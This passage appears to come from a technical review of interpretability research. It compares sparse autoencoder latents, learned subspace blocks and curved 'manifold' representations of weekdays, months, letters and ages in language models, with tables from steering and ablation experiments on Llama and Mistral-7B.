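| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

Only comparisons within a row are safe, because the published figures may use a different scale for each task. An average distance of 5.21, taken literally, would mean an overlap of about half a percent, which does not fit the smooth, orderly changes that Wurgaft and colleagues describe for ages.

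The curve's advantage also comes partly from how it is constructed, since it passes through the centroids of the intermediate answers, where the model should behave almost normally. *Manifold* may be too strong a word for a smooth line through seven weekday averages. *Single Token Geometry 04*, a post promoting a rival framework called Deep Manifold, calls the work important but objects that it doesn't define the term well enough.

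Both routes start and end at the same centroids, so a user who replaces the activation with Thursday's centroid gets Thursday either way. The route matters for partial changes, such as making someone in a story slightly older. It also matters when a user adds a steering vector without knowing how far to go, because the activation may stop at an unnatural point between the centroids.

Wurgaft and colleagues extended the comparison to two dimensions. They assigned arbitrary words to fixed places on a five-by-five grid and gave Llama long sequences of these words generated by a random walk on the grid. The model's activations came to form a surface that matched the grid. Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the predicted row and left the column nearly unchanged, while moving along a straight path again made the predictions jump between distant positions. They found similar behaviour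 in a small video model that predicts the motion of a car in a valley. On the straight path, the car in the predicted frames blurred and then jumped to its destination.

In all of these tasks, the order is known and the output is a single next word, frame or position. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether abstract traits such as flattery have a comparable geometry, and how steering along it would affect longer passages.

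### Adding a whole concept in Mistral

Dalili and Mahdavi steered Mistral-7B with SASA blocks instead of fitted curves. Their prompts give a sentence, then repeat it up to the name of a month or weekday, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They replaced the name in the first sentence with an unrelated noun such as "lamp" and added a vector from the relevant block to that noun's layer 8 activation. They then measured the total probability the model gave to month or weekday names at the end of the prompt.

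| Vector added, at strength 2 | Any month name | Any weekday name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| From the concept's best block | 78.7% | 80.1% |
| From the concept's second-best block | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| From the other concept's block | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| Random direction | 5.9% | 5.9% |

All the added vectors had the same length, so the effect depends on their direction and not only on their length. The vectors also worked in unfamiliar contexts. In sentences about weekdays, the month vector raised month names from 0.6% to 56.8%.

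A second experiment left the names in place and removed the block's eight-dimensional subspace from the activation. The probability of month names fell from 86.1% to 40.9%, and that of weekday names from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing a random subspace changed neither. The remaining probabilities suggest that the model also uses information outside the block to repeat the name. For example, earlier layers may have already copied information about the name to the positions of later words.

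These experiments are good evidence that the blocks affect the output, but the addition test gives little evidence about curves. Dalili and Mahdavi obtained each vector by averaging the block's contributions over all the names in the family. On a ring, this averaging largely cancels the differences between January and July and leaves the direction from the origin to the ring's centre. Adding the vector therefore promotes months in general rather than a particular month. This is ordinary steering along a straight line, and it works because the target is the whole class.

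Moving activations around the rings of days and months in Mistral also changed the model's calendar predictions, which is closer to steering along a manifold. Neither experiment tests an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so they do not show how much better a block steers than a well-chosen latent or group of latents.

### Whether manifolds explain earlier failures

Bhalla and colleagues propose that manifolds explain three known complaints about sparse autoencoders: that repeated training runs learn different latents, that steering with single latents works poorly, and that automatic labels are unreliable. They also mention that probes on latents have given disappointing results, and say more cautiously that manifolds can partly explain many of these problems.

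The first explanation has the most direct test, a comparison of different autoencoders. It does not show that curved concepts cause the dictionaries to disagree, because training from different random starting points can produce different dictionaries even when concepts are straight.

In a 2025 benchmark, sparse autoencoder latents did worse at steering than *difference-in-means*, a much simpler method that averages the activations of texts with a concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. Difference-in-means also gives one straight direction, so curvature alone cannot explain why the latents did worse.

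One version of the manifold explanation still holds despite this objection. A difference-in-means vector points towards the centre of the whole concept, like the month vector in Mistral, while a local latent points towards one patch of the manifold. A latent for March is therefore the wrong straight direction for making a model write about months in general. Latents can also steer badly for reasons unrelated to curves. The label may be wrong, the steering strength may be unsuitable, or a latent that helps reconstruction may have little effect on the output.

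Wurgaft and colleagues make a similar argument about steering in general. They suggest that its side effects, such as less fluent text and unintended changes, come from assuming flat geometry. Their experiments support this for probabilities on small, ordered tasks. Much of the practical complaint about steering concerns the fluency of longer text, and they did not measure whether following a curve improves it.

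An alternative explanation for the disappointing probing results is that the encoder loses some information when it computes latents from the activation vector, whereas a linear probe on the vector itself can use any direction. With enough training examples, the latents may add little even if every concept is a straight line. When examples are scarce, they could still help if a few of them isolate the relevant fact. SASA's later success at identifying family members shows that the choice of units can matter, but because of its selection rule, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from representing curves.

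### The case for local latents

The same research also supports a more favourable view of tiling. Local latents are readable, and their automatic labels score slightly higher than those of SASA blocks. Bhalla and colleagues cite practical successes of sparse autoencoders, such as helping to debug deployed models and find candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data. Goodfire still considers directions useful for decomposing activations, as long as researchers keep their limits in mind.

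Brains also use local codes for continuous quantities, as with place cells. This comparison supports tiling as a workable way to represent a position, provided that something reads the cells together. The ten character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku meet this condition reasonably well, since researchers could interpret them as a group. The comparison does not support interpreting each latent separately, which Bhalla and colleagues criticize.

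Researchers who replace latents with blocks still have to interpret the blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi point out that a learned subspace does not come with meaningful coordinates, and that they often had to inspect blocks by hand. A researcher who finds six directions for calendar terms must then work out what each region of the block represents. A set of local latents roughly maps those regions from the start.

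Some of the curvature may also be unimportant to the model's computation. On an ideal weekday circle, curvature makes little difference to short moves, because a straight line between neighbouring days stays at least 90% of the radius from the centre. The best evidence on longer moves is a second test by Wurgaft and colleagues, which does not assume the activation curve. They chose a sequence of natural outputs, such as the gradual shift from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce it. They then measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve, with 1 as a perfect match.

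| Task | Path found from outputs | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The search recovered much of the curve for weekdays, months and letters, which is strong evidence that their curvature matters to the output. The match for ages was much weaker. Either the search did not find the best path, or the model can produce nearly the same sequence of ages from activations well away from the curve. In the second case, an autoencoder could miss some of the curve's bends without losing much of what the model uses to answer.
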